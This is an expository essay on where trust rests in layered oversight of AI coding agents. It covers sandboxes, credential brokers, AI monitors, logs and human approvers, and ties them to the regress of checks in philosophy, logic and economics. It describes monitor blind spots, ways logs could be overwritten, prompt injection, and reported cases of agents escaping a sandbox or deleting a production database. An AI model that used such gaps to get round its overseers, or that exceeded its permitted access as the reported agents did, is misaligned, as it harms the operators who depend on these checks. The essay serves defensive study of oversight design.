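# Where trust ultimately rests when oversight layers are stacked around AI systems

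## What surrounds an AI agent, and what it means to trust a part of it

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task by calling software tools in a loop. The model picks a tool, receives the result and picks again until the task is finished. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the field similarly and includes web browsers, compilers and desktop programs among the tools. An agent may have already acted on its mistake by the time a person notices, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it.

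Companies that run agents therefore surround them with checks. Some are trained into the model itself to help it resist manipulation. Others are built into the software around the model or carried out by people who approve and audit what it does. Engineers call each check a layer, and each is meant to stop or reveal a harmful action even if other checks fail. But every layer works only if something else works, which raises an old question in computer security about where trust finally rests, and whether another layer reduces the trust required or only adds one more thing to trust.

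### A coding agent and five checks

The example here is an invented company that sells bookkeeping software over the internet and uses a coding agent to maintain it. The agent edits the program, runs tests and may deploy new versions to the servers that customers use. The company's five checks all have real counterparts. Several come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has published unusually full accounts of how it contains its own coding agent, Claude Code.

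The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files they can touch and which computers they can reach. The key to the company's servers stays outside the sandbox with a credential broker, a service that holds passwords and keys and uses them on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never sees them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a broker for git, the tool programmers use to store and share versions of their code. Software in the sandbox identifies itself to the broker with a credential of limited scope. The broker verifies that credential, checks that the request concerns the permitted branch of the code, and only then attaches the real key and passes the request on. At the bookkeeping company, the broker also requires a recorded approval from a person before it uses the deployment key.

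A monitor, here a second AI model, reads each of the agent's actions before it runs and blocks those that look dangerous. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor that instead reviews sessions after they end and passes suspicious cases to people, so it can reveal harm but not prevent it. Every action also goes into an append-only log, where programs can add entries but not change or delete them. Finally, an engineer, called the approver, must approve each deployment.

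| Check | What it stops or reveals | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Stops commands that reach files or computers outside a permitted set | A sound operating system underneath; correct lists of what to permit; a successful start |
| Credential broker | Stops the agent from taking the key, and stops deployments that break the rules | Secrecy of its own key; correct rules; genuine approval records |
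| AI monitor | Stops actions that look dangerous or exceed what the user asked for | A view of all the actions; sound judgement; the power to block in time |
| Append-only log | Stops nothing; reveals afterwards what the agent did | Write protection; complete entries; a reader |
| Human approver | Stops deployments that a competent engineer would refuse | Attention; expertise; a true description of the change; a broker that obeys a refusal |

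Some entries in the right-hand column are easy to overlook. Programs in Claude Code's sandbox share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so Anthropic warns that a kernel flaw could in theory let them out. The sandbox must also be running. If it cannot start because software is missing or the computer is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it, though a setting makes Claude Code exit instead. A company that never changed the default may believe it has a sandbox on machines where it has none.

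A log needs more than write protection. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) ask whether an investigator can trust the logs, since an attacker might try to cover their tracks. Even an intact log may contain little useful information. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), once an attacker has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call", an ordinary request from one program to another.

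Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence of how attentive approvers are. It reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but that figure alone proves little because most prompts concern harmless commands. It also describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 refused it. About 17% of those who met the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than an engineer at the bookkeeping company, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic monitor that did far better on the same commands. The decline within a session is harder to explain by either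 fact. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a deployment is such a change.

One check can also interfere with another. Anthropic ran one of its products inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which isolates an agent more strongly than a sandbox on a shared kernel. Corporate security teams then found that their monitoring software could not observe activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs from the machine afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

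### Trust as accepted dependence

The entries in the right-hand column are dependences, and the standard terms for them come from the study of reliable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects, or would affect, that of A. Dependence ranges from total, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none. The paper defines trust as "accepted dependence". A system can be sound in one respect and unsound in another, so it helps to name the property involved. A trusts B for a property if A's having that property depends on B behaving correctly, and someone has accepted that dependence. The bookkeeping company trusts the broker for the secrecy of the deployment key, but it doesn't depend on the log for this, because the key would stay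 secret if the log vanished.

Acceptance can be written into a contract, but it can also be implicit, unthinking, or even unwilling, when A has no alternative. Avižienis and colleagues measure trust by the extent to which A fails to provide means of tolerating B's failures, regardless of what anyone says or feels. By this measure, a company that has nothing in place to catch its agent's errors trusts the agent completely, even if it declares that it doesn't.

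On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working on a routine task when it misused an access token with full powers, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (2026). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026) cautions that part of the story is the chatbot's own account. It also reports that the data was eventually recovered and that the company had not realised the token allowed that kind of access. PocketOS had been depending on the agent to leave that token alone, and nobody there had considered whether to accept this.

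Trust is distinct from trustworthiness, reliability, confidence and assurance. A component is *trustworthy* if the evidence justifies depending on it. *Reliability* is narrower. Avižienis and colleagues define it as continuity of correct service and list it separately from confidentiality. Suppose the broker handles every deployment correctly for two years, but an intruder copied its key in the first week. The broker was reliable, but the company was wrong to rely on it for secrecy. *Confidence* is a state of the people involved. It can rise because an engineer has tested the broker or because a salesman was persuasive, but only the tests help show whether the broker deserves it. *Assurance* is best reserved for confidence based on good grounds for believing that a system has a stated property.

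### Why "trusted" can be a warning

Calling someone trusted is praise in everyday speech, but in computer security it often means nearly the reverse. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* uses the US National Security Agency's definitions, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. The opening chapter, *What Is Security Engineering?* (2008), illustrates the difference with an agency employee seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. It describes him as "trusted but not trustworthy", unless the sale was an authorised operation.

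The chapter also records rival definitions. In a British military definition, a trusted element is one whose integrity nobody can establish by observing it from outside while it runs. Others use the word for a system that some authority has approved. Anderson, only half seriously, adds a system "which won't get me fired if it gets hacked on my watch". These definitions turn up in product literature, where "trusted" may mean only that someone formally approved the product.

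Under the agency's definition, an engineer who writes "trusted" beside the broker in a diagram is marking a place where the company can get hurt, however good or bad the broker is. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list such components for agents in general. They call them the trusted computing base, meaning all the components whose failure could break a system's security policy. The list includes the sandbox, the brokers, the storage for secrets and the model's own weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. They also insist that engineers should treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validate what it produces. These positions are consistent if "trusted" describes dependence, though they would contradict each other if the word had its everyday meaning. A corrupted model could do great damage, so designers should make less of the system depend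 on it.

Avižienis and colleagues give three options when B is not good enough for what A needs from it: improve B, reduce A's dependence on it, or provide a way to tolerate its failures. For a tired approver, improvement might mean training, though it is doubtful how much training helps by the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. Claude Code's sandbox is an attempt to reduce dependence on the approver. It lets the agent work freely within fixed limits, and Anthropic found in its own use that this cut permission prompts by 84%. The system then relies less on the approver and more on the sandbox, which is an improvement only if the sandbox is trustworthy.

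### Redundant checks and links

The word "layer" suggests a stack of barriers, each of which an intruder must get through. Some checks do work this way. In the bookkeeping company, a faulty deployment goes ahead only if both the monitor and the approver pass it. Such checks are redundant, meaning that any one of them is enough to stop the harm.

Other parts, by contrast, provide protection only if all of them hold. A sandbox restricts both files and network connections, and Anthropic stresses that it needs both. A compromised agent could send out sensitive files if the network were unrestricted, or break out of the sandbox and gain network access if files were unrestricted. The two restrictions therefore don't count as two layers, and each additional part that the sandbox depends on adds another way for it to fail.

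Redundant parts and links are easy to confuse because we describe each with the words "both must". Both reviewers must say yes before a deployment goes ahead, and both restrictions must hold before the sandbox contains anything. The test is whether a particular harm would still be stopped if one part failed. If it would, the parts are redundant for that harm, and if not, the part that failed is a link.

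Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a monitor with two stages. A fast filter that leans towards blocking runs first, and a slower stage reasons about the actions it flags before deciding whether to block them. The slower stage can't catch a dangerous command that the filter misses, so both stages must work for the command to be blocked. The slower stage is there to reduce false alarms, and Anthropic says it lets a few more dangerous actions through.

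The same component can be both a redundant check and a link that another check depends on. The company's broker refuses any deployment that breaks its rules, such as one from an untested branch of the code. Against the harm "untested code reaches the customers", the broker is a redundant check alongside the monitor and the approver. But it is also a link for the approver, whose refusal has an effect only because the broker will not use the key without a recorded approval. If the broker fails in such a way that it uses the key for every request, the company loses both the broker's own check and the approver's veto, and only the monitor remains of the three apparent barriers. The approver and the monitor may not help at all against another harm, theft of the deployment key, because someone who copies the key from the broker's memory need not go through the agent.

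### Accident, attacker, and the model itself

A check can fail even when nothing is working against it. The sandbox may not start, the log's disk may fill up, or the approver may be distracted. Agents also have accidents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026) concerns an agent that mishandled junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. People may also try to defeat the check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count among possible attackers whoever wrote a web page the agent will read, a supplier of software it uses, and an insider with access to its configuration. Finally, the agent itself may find a way around the check, a kind of failure that arises only when the overseen system can plan.

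This last case does not require malice. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it misjudges the effect of an action, it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads (a *prompt injection*), it pursues a goal of its own, or it is "overeager", solving the user's problem by means the user would not have allowed. Misjudgement belongs with accidents and prompt injection with attackers. Overeagerness is harder to classify. Avižienis and colleagues, who sort human-made faults by whether someone meant harm, would presumably call it non-malicious, since the agent has no hostile aim. For a check, though, intent matters less than whether something is searching for a gap. An agent trying to finish its task may search for one, whereas a failing disk does not. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The company adds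 that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, so reducing accidents need not reduce overeagerness.

Whether a monitor is trustworthy therefore depends on the threat. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the system removes the agent's own prose and the results its tools return. Removing the prose prevents the agent from talking the monitor into a bad decision, and removing the results keeps out text that an outsider has planted on a web page. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the monitor sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up. The monitor also relies on the user's messages as the standard for what is permitted. In an internal exercise, a researcher deceived an employee into giving the agent harmful instructions, and defences based on the user's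 intent had nothing unusual to detect. The monitor's design therefore protects it well against a persuasive agent but leaves it poorly placed to stop an attacker who works through the user.

How trustworthy the log is can depend just as much on the threat. Spare disks protect it against accidents, and write protection keeps outsiders from altering it. But the agent in the example can deploy to the company's servers, and if the program that writes the log runs on one of them, a routine deployment could replace it. The write protection would still preserve the old entries, but the new program would determine what was recorded from then on. To protect the log against the agent as well, the company has to keep the logging program on a machine that the broker's deployment key doesn't give access to.

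## The argument that every check needs another check

Moving the logging program to a separate machine protects the log from the agent, but the company then depends on that machine and on whoever administers it. Someone can ask what assures the company about the administrator, and can ask the same about whatever the company answers. Set out in full, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Assurance about an agent rests on a check.
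2. A check gives assurance only if there is assurance about the check.
3. Nothing gives assurance about itself.
4. A chain of checks that never ends, or that loops back on itself, gives no assurance.

The conclusion that nobody can have any assurance about an agent does follow from the premises. A chain of checks must end, loop or go on forever. The fourth premise rules out loops and endless chains. If the chain ends, nothing gives assurance about the last check, because a check cannot give assurance about itself. The last check therefore gives no assurance about the one before it, and so on down to the agent.

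Yet companies can tell good credential brokers from bad ones, so at least one of the premises must be false or too strong.

### The premises at the bookkeeping company

The first premise would still apply if the company took away the agent's ability to deploy and had engineers deploy by hand. There would be no agent deployments to check, but the company's confidence would rest on the belief that the agent has no other route to the servers. PocketOS held a similar belief until its agent found a token with full powers. To justify that belief, someone has to check for stray tokens.

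The second premise, that a check gives assurance only if there is assurance about it, needs qualification. A sound sandbox contains the agent even if nobody has ever examined it, but the company then has no reason to be confident in it. The premise is right that some such reason is needed. It is wrong if it means that the reason must amount to certainty, or must come from a further layer each time.

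Suppose one in a hundred of the agent's attempted deployments comes from an untested branch, and the company can accept one attempt in ten thousand getting through that way. The company then needs evidence that the broker passes no more than one forbidden request in a hundred. An engineer sends the broker 300 forbidden requests, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, it would refuse all 300 less than 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. The engineer has relied on a test script and on the requests resembling those the agent will make, and could be wrong about either. But anyone can open the file and read some of the requests, which is much easier than judging the broker without any evidence. The calculation treats failures as chance events, so it is little help against an agent that searches for the one request the broker mishandles.

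A component can sometimes provide evidence about its own condition, contrary to the claim that nothing gives assurance about itself. A disk that runs a self-test often detects its own damage, because a scratched surface leaves the test program intact. But an intruder who has replaced the broker's program can make it report that all is well. A self-report is evidence only to the extent that a faulty component would have reported something different. Self-tests are therefore useful against many accidents but nearly useless against an attacker who controls the component.

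### The same regress in the theory of knowledge

The premise about endless and looping chains is ancient. The Greek sceptic Agrippa, whose arguments survive in the writings of Sextus Empiricus, observed that anyone who gives a reason for a belief can be asked for a reason for that reason. The reasons then go on for ever, return to one already given, or stop at something asserted without a reason. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, and each branch has defenders.

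Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. For example, a person who seems to see red needs no argument to believe that they seem to see it. The counterpart in an engineered system is the root of trust, a component that the designers accept without a further check inside the system. The analogy is loose, because someone chose the chip or broker that serves as the root, and it can be defective, so it lacks the special standing that philosophers claim for immediate experience.

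Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another by fitting together. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every transaction appears in two places, so a clerk who mistypes one entry produces totals that disagree. Comparing the accounts reveals the error even though neither is the foundation for the other. The bookkeeping company could likewise compare the broker's list of deployments with a list from the servers. The comparison would miss a false entry that someone had made consistently in both lists, and it would fail entirely if the broker supplied both. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding monitors does not help when they all read the same record and that record leaves the question open.

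Fewer philosophers defend the endless chain. Infinitists, of whom Peter Klein is the best known, hold that a belief can be justified if a new reason is always available, even though nobody will ever go through them all. In engineering, this would be a promise to commission another audit whenever someone raises a doubt. That policy is reasonable for a while, but audits cost money, and on the day of a deployment the company must act on the ones it has.

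The analogy with knowledge fails in other ways too. Agrippa's opponent wants to be justified in believing something at all, whereas the company wants to keep the risk of a bad deployment below a figure it has chosen. The company can also redesign what it is uncertain about. If it cannot get good evidence about the approver, it can make less depend on the approver. A philosopher who doubts the external world has no such option. Some of the company's checks are also people, who behave differently when their pay depends on the result.

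### What Gödel and Löb proved

Two theorems of mathematical logic seem to prove the premise about self-assurance, but only in one setting, which is narrower than people often suppose.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013), no consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

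The proof of Gödel's second theorem builds on his first, which gives a statement G that the system cannot prove if it is consistent. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, explains that the second theorem essentially repeats this reasoning inside the system, which yields a proof of "if the system is consistent, then G". If the system could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

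A system's proof of its own consistency would have been poor assurance anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Similarly, a report from the intruder's broker that all is well gives little assurance, because the broker would report anything.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns trust in particular conclusions. Let T be a formal system of the same kind and φ any statement in its language. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic reasoning in mathematics, interprets this as a result about trust, where one proof system trusts another about φ if the first proves "if the second proves φ, then φ is true". Under this definition, a system can trust itself about a statement only if it could have proved the statement without that trust.

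Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Adding the negation of φ to T as an axiom gives a larger system that can prove that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the larger system is consistent, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. The negation of φ therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

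Neither theorem gives any reason to think that a particular system is unsound. Another system can often prove its consistency, but one may then ask whether that other system is consistent. Alan Turing studied a series of systems, each made stronger by adding the statement that the previous one is consistent. Li and colleagues recount that, with well-chosen steps, every true statement of a basic kind, such as that every whole number has some checkable property, becomes provable at some stage. Adding each axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always recognise which ways of continuing the series past its infinite stages are valid, so even in mathematics an endless chain leaves something for a person to accept.

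The theorems also allow a system to give a good deal of partial assurance about itself. ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, has infinitely many axioms and cannot prove them all consistent together, but it can prove that any finite set of them is consistent. Most of what a company wants to know about its software concerns neither consistency nor the soundness of a proof system. A proof that the broker never writes the deployment key into the log is about the broker, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent it. Anyone who relies on the proof must still accept the system in which it was written, which is accepted dependence in the sense used by Avižienis and colleagues. As the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, accepting a set of axioms already means accepting that they are consistent, even though the axioms do not prove it.

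### Agents that must trust their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and asked whether it could build a successor or rewrite itself. They called agents that approve highly similar successors "tiling" agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

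The first agent would naturally reason that its successor will act only after proving that the action serves the goal, and that whatever the successor proves is true, so the successor's actions will serve the goal. It needs this general argument because it cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. But if both agents use the same proof system, the second premise requires the system to prove its own soundness, which Löb's theorem rules out. The first agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. That successor must then choose a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

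Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their work, describes two of their constructions, in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper also proposes a more modest arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act. The first agent then only has to assess judgements about particular actions, rather than grant a general permission. The bookkeeping company does something similar: its agent can propose deployments, but only the broker can carry them out.

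The obstacle also depends on the agent demanding proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. By their definition, an agent trusts another, possibly its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They sketch proofs that certain agents, which choose actions by their expected value, never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

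The simplest of these proofs covers an agent that chooses its entire policy, meaning its response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. It assumes that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, so a policy with self-modification earns no more reward than the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent never has to trust a separate decision by its later self. A second result covers an agent that decides one case at a time, but it must also assume that the agent's separate choices never work against one another. The agent then trusts itself, in their words, because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They go on to look for weaker assumptions.

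Escaping Löb's theorem has not removed the need to accept something. Trust in this sense is also not evidence of trustworthiness, because an agent with harmful goals could meet the same conditions and be just as willing to leave itself unmodified.

### Who monitors the monitor

Economists have studied this regress in firms. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered teamwork, such as two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each is tempted to let the other do more. The firm can employ someone to watch them, but the watcher may be lazy too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed making the watcher the owner, who pays the others agreed wages and keeps whatever is left. Because the owner loses money when idleness goes unnoticed, the owner needs no further watcher.

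Their solution ends the chain with a person who bears the loss. At the bookkeeping company, that person is the owner, who will lose customers if the agent ruins their accounts. But an owner may be unable to judge a deployment, and ownership can create a new incentive to misreport. If wages depend on the owner's report of how well people worked, the owner saves money by reporting that they worked badly.

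In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced the question to the Roman satirist Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the men he set to guard his wife. A second level of guardians would need a third, and Hurwicz remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Plato had thought the problem absurd, because a guardian ought not to need a guard. Hurwicz disagreed with both Juvenal and Plato, observing that people enforce many rules tolerably well, and he looked for the reasons.

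Sometimes a physical device replaces the guard, like the spikes at a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Sometimes a person with enough power or standing to discipline the others is honest. Hurwicz called such people intervenors and thought they were rare but did exist. Voters can also oversee the officials who supervise the police, because they can vote those officials out, and the police in turn guard the voters. Three guards can also form a circle in which the first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

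The circle challenges the premise that a loop gives no assurance. But Hurwicz said it works on the condition that watching a guard makes that guard behave truthfully. This assumes much of what needs to be shown. Three guards who agree to split the treasure can still watch one another in a circle.

Hurwicz also explained why a set of rules can look self-enforcing when it isn't. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but the calculation covers only moves that the rules allow. The "true game" also includes illegal moves, so the rules hold only if players gain less by breaking them than by obeying them. Some economists had overlooked this and inferred that such an arrangement needs no enforcement. An engineer makes the same mistake by concluding that the deployment key is safe because none of the operations that the agent's tools offer reveals it. That conclusion leaves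 out whatever else the agent can do from inside the sandbox.

### Rahman's planted deviations

A busy employer with ordinary staff can't count on an honest guard or watch in person. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract for this case, in which monitoring takes effort and only the monitor knows what they saw. The working-paper version, Rahman (2010), introduces the problem with a restaurant example. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can claim it without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

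The contract works as follows:

1. On some nights, chosen unpredictably, Ann secretly takes money from the till.
2. Bob counts the till, or doesn't, and makes his report.
3. If Ann took money, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. If she took none, she pays him only if he reports that the till is correct.

Bob cannot know which report will earn his wage unless he counts. Ann can judge his report without counting the money herself, because she knows what she took.

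Rahman's numerical example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, but the numbers also fit the approver at the bookkeeping company. Suppose the company plants a dangerous change in one deployment out of ten, and reading a change takes the approver effort worth 1. The company pays the approver 1/0.9 (about 1.11) for approving an ordinary deployment, 1/0.1 (10) for refusing a planted one, and nothing for a wrong answer.

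| What the approver does | Average pay from ordinary deployments | Average pay from planted ones | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each change and answers honestly | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Approves everything unread | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuses everything unread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The three totals are equal, so the approver gains nothing by cheating. That is the minimum required, and a company would presumably want a margin. If it raises both payments by a tenth, reading yields 2.2 and either shortcut yields 2.1.

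The fewer dangerous changes an employer plants, the larger the reward for catching each one must be. If one change in a thousand is planted, the reward is 1,000 times the cost of reading a change. Rahman therefore calls the enforcement *virtual*. An employer that can make large enough payments can get as close as it likes to having no misbehavior and no planted changes, but it can't reach that point, because a monitor who knew that nothing was ever planted would stop looking.

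Institutions already do this in various forms. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and that police departments left wallets of marked money near their own patrol officers. The dangerous command that Anthropic's research vendor showed its testers was also a planted deviation, though it was used to measure attention, not to determine pay.

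Bob may find a way of slacking that Ann has not thought of, which seems to restart the regress under this contract. Rahman divides such behaviour by whether it changes the reports. If it changes them in some situation that the employer can create, the employer can occasionally create that situation to make the behaviour unprofitable. If it never changes them, whatever anyone else does, as when Bob counts the notes left-handed, then it works as well as monitoring and still catches the workers. Bob may depart from that behaviour too, and from the next, but because he has finitely many possible actions, the sequence reaches a behaviour that he cannot profitably abandon without being detected. So the employer needs to be able to detect the workers' misconduct, but some of the monitor's departures from instructions can go undetected without harm.

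For the approver, this means that much depends on which changes are planted. If they are all crude, an approver who looks only for crude changes earns full pay, and the company doesn't learn whether the approver would catch subtle ones.

### What the mechanism assumes

Rahman's monitor sees the truth whenever he makes the effort. Human reviewers are less dependable. The vendor's testers may have been tired as well as unmotivated, and payment can't make an exhausted person attentive. The contract also works only on someone who cares about being paid. It can motivate the approver, but the AI monitor has no wage to lose, so planted commands can only measure how well it works. The other half of the scheme, in which the owner pays Friday for work that Robinson has verified, doesn't carry over either. The agent has no wage, and the company can't count on it to behave well between tests.

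Ann's rule depends on her knowing the right answer. If the agent produces a dangerous change by itself and the approver refuses it, the rule pays nothing, because the company did not plant the change. The approver can't tell planted dangerous changes from the agent's own, and so still does better to refuse both. But the company did not expect this refusal and needs somebody to determine whether it was right, so genuine defects still require a further check.

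The planted changes must also do no harm if the approver misses them. Rahman suggests that an employer can avoid the losses from real shirking by asking the worker to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. The company would have the broker discard every planted deployment, even after the approver accepts it, so the test also depends on the broker.

The contract depends above all on secrecy. Friday knows whether the owner told him to shirk, and if he tells Robinson, Robinson can collect his pay without looking. Rahman concedes that the contract doesn't prevent this collusion. In a variant he gives, Friday has no reason to tell Robinson the truth for free, but Robinson can still buy the information. Rahman argues that adding a second worker makes a collusion-proof contract possible. Under that contract, the payments among the three employees also always sum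 to zero, so the owner neither gains nor loses by any outcome. The chain of checks ends with the owner because the owner has no motive to misstate the secret instructions.

Strulovici (2021) is less hopeful in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*. He calls Rahman's scheme ingenious but vulnerable to a corrupt bargain between the owner and the worker. He also objects to Hurwicz's circle, where each guard has some indirect control over his own watcher. His own model is an endless chain of monitors. The first investigates a possible criminal and may accuse him, the second investigates whether that accusation had any basis, and so on. Each investigation takes effort and sometimes fails. Any monitor who discovers wrongdoing can offer to hide it for a bribe.

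Two requirements then force rewards to grow at every link. To make exposure more attractive than a bribe, a monitor's reward must be at least as large as the punishment that the wrongdoer would pay to avoid. To discourage invented accusations, the monitor must face a punishment larger than the reward, because the next investigator won't always catch the lie. If an investigation succeeds half the time and costs a tenth of the largest reward available, rewards grow by at least 5% a round under Strulovici's formula and pass the limit within about 45 rounds. From that point nobody investigates honestly, which removes the reason to do so one round earlier, and so on back to the first monitor. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians when rewards have a limit and neighbours can collude.

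The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, and Strulovici takes it to show how much institutions depend on people who do. Hurwicz's intervenors are such people. The bookkeeping company can't end the regress by spending money either, if everyone it employs can be bribed.

### Which premises survive

Assurance about an agent does rest on a check, if "check" includes an engineer searching for stray tokens. The claim that nothing gives assurance about itself is true of any failure that would also corrupt the self-report, and it is a theorem for a proof system's general soundness. It is not true of the scratched disk. Endless chains of checks give no usable assurance, because the money runs out and Strulovici's monitors give up even sooner. Loops of checkers fail when their members collude or share a false record, but a loop whose members have separate evidence can expose mistakes,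 as double-entry accounts do.

The argument wrongly assumes that a check gives assurance only if another check of equal standing gives assurance about it. A person does need some reason to rely on the broker, but that reason can be its record of 300 refused requests, or an owner who loses money when it fails. The reason has to be good enough for the risk the company has chosen to run and the kind of failure it fears, but it doesn't have to be beyond doubt.

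The company must still accept something without a further check, but it can choose what. The final check could be a person answering the fiftieth approval prompt of the afternoon, or a broker with a few hundred lines of code that two engineers have read and tested. The evidence on approvers in that position is discouraging. The broker is the better choice, although it runs on an operating system with millions of lines of code that nobody at the company has read.

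## The trusted computing base: keeping what must be trusted small

Two engineers can read a few hundred lines of broker code in an afternoon, but a flaw in the operating system could still expose the deployment key. The company therefore trusts the operating system to keep the key secret, along with the processor, the broker's rules and anyone who can change those rules. These and the broker itself are part of the trusted computing base, or TCB. Since the early 1970s, engineers have tried to make the TCB small enough to examine in full.

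### The reference monitor

The idea arose because the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers and, in some cases, write their own programs on them. Physical barriers and protected communication lines kept outsiders away but could not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that commercial operating systems could not resist such a user, because their designers had prepared only for accidents. Every known attempt by a "tiger team", a group that tests a system by trying to break into it, had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have proved little, since the team might have missed a flaw.

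The panel favoured a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It looks up each attempt in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. At the bookkeeping company, the agent's row might contain "read" and "write" under the source code and nothing under the customers' accounts. If the agent tries to open an account, the monitor finds no permission and blocks the attempt.

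Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do this checking:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The monitor's size is limited so that people can justify their confidence that it works correctly, which they couldn't do for a huge monitor even if it had no flaws.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000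 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "economy of mechanism" among its design principles and explains why it matters especially for security. Employees complain when a payroll program miscalculates, but ordinary use won't reveal that a broker accepts forged approvals, because ordinary users don't try to forge them. Engineers therefore have to look for such flaws line by line. If an engineer can study 200 lines an hour, a broker of 400 lines takes two hours. At the same rate, 250,000 instructions would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, and the engineer would forget most of the early code before finishing.

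### Dependence decides what belongs in the TCB

The US Defense Department made the TCB an official concept in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It defined the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Correct enforcement was to depend only on these mechanisms and on administrators entering the right settings, such as each user's clearance. The definition has outlasted the standard, which the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) dates to December 1985 and judges only an interim stage because of its shortcomings.

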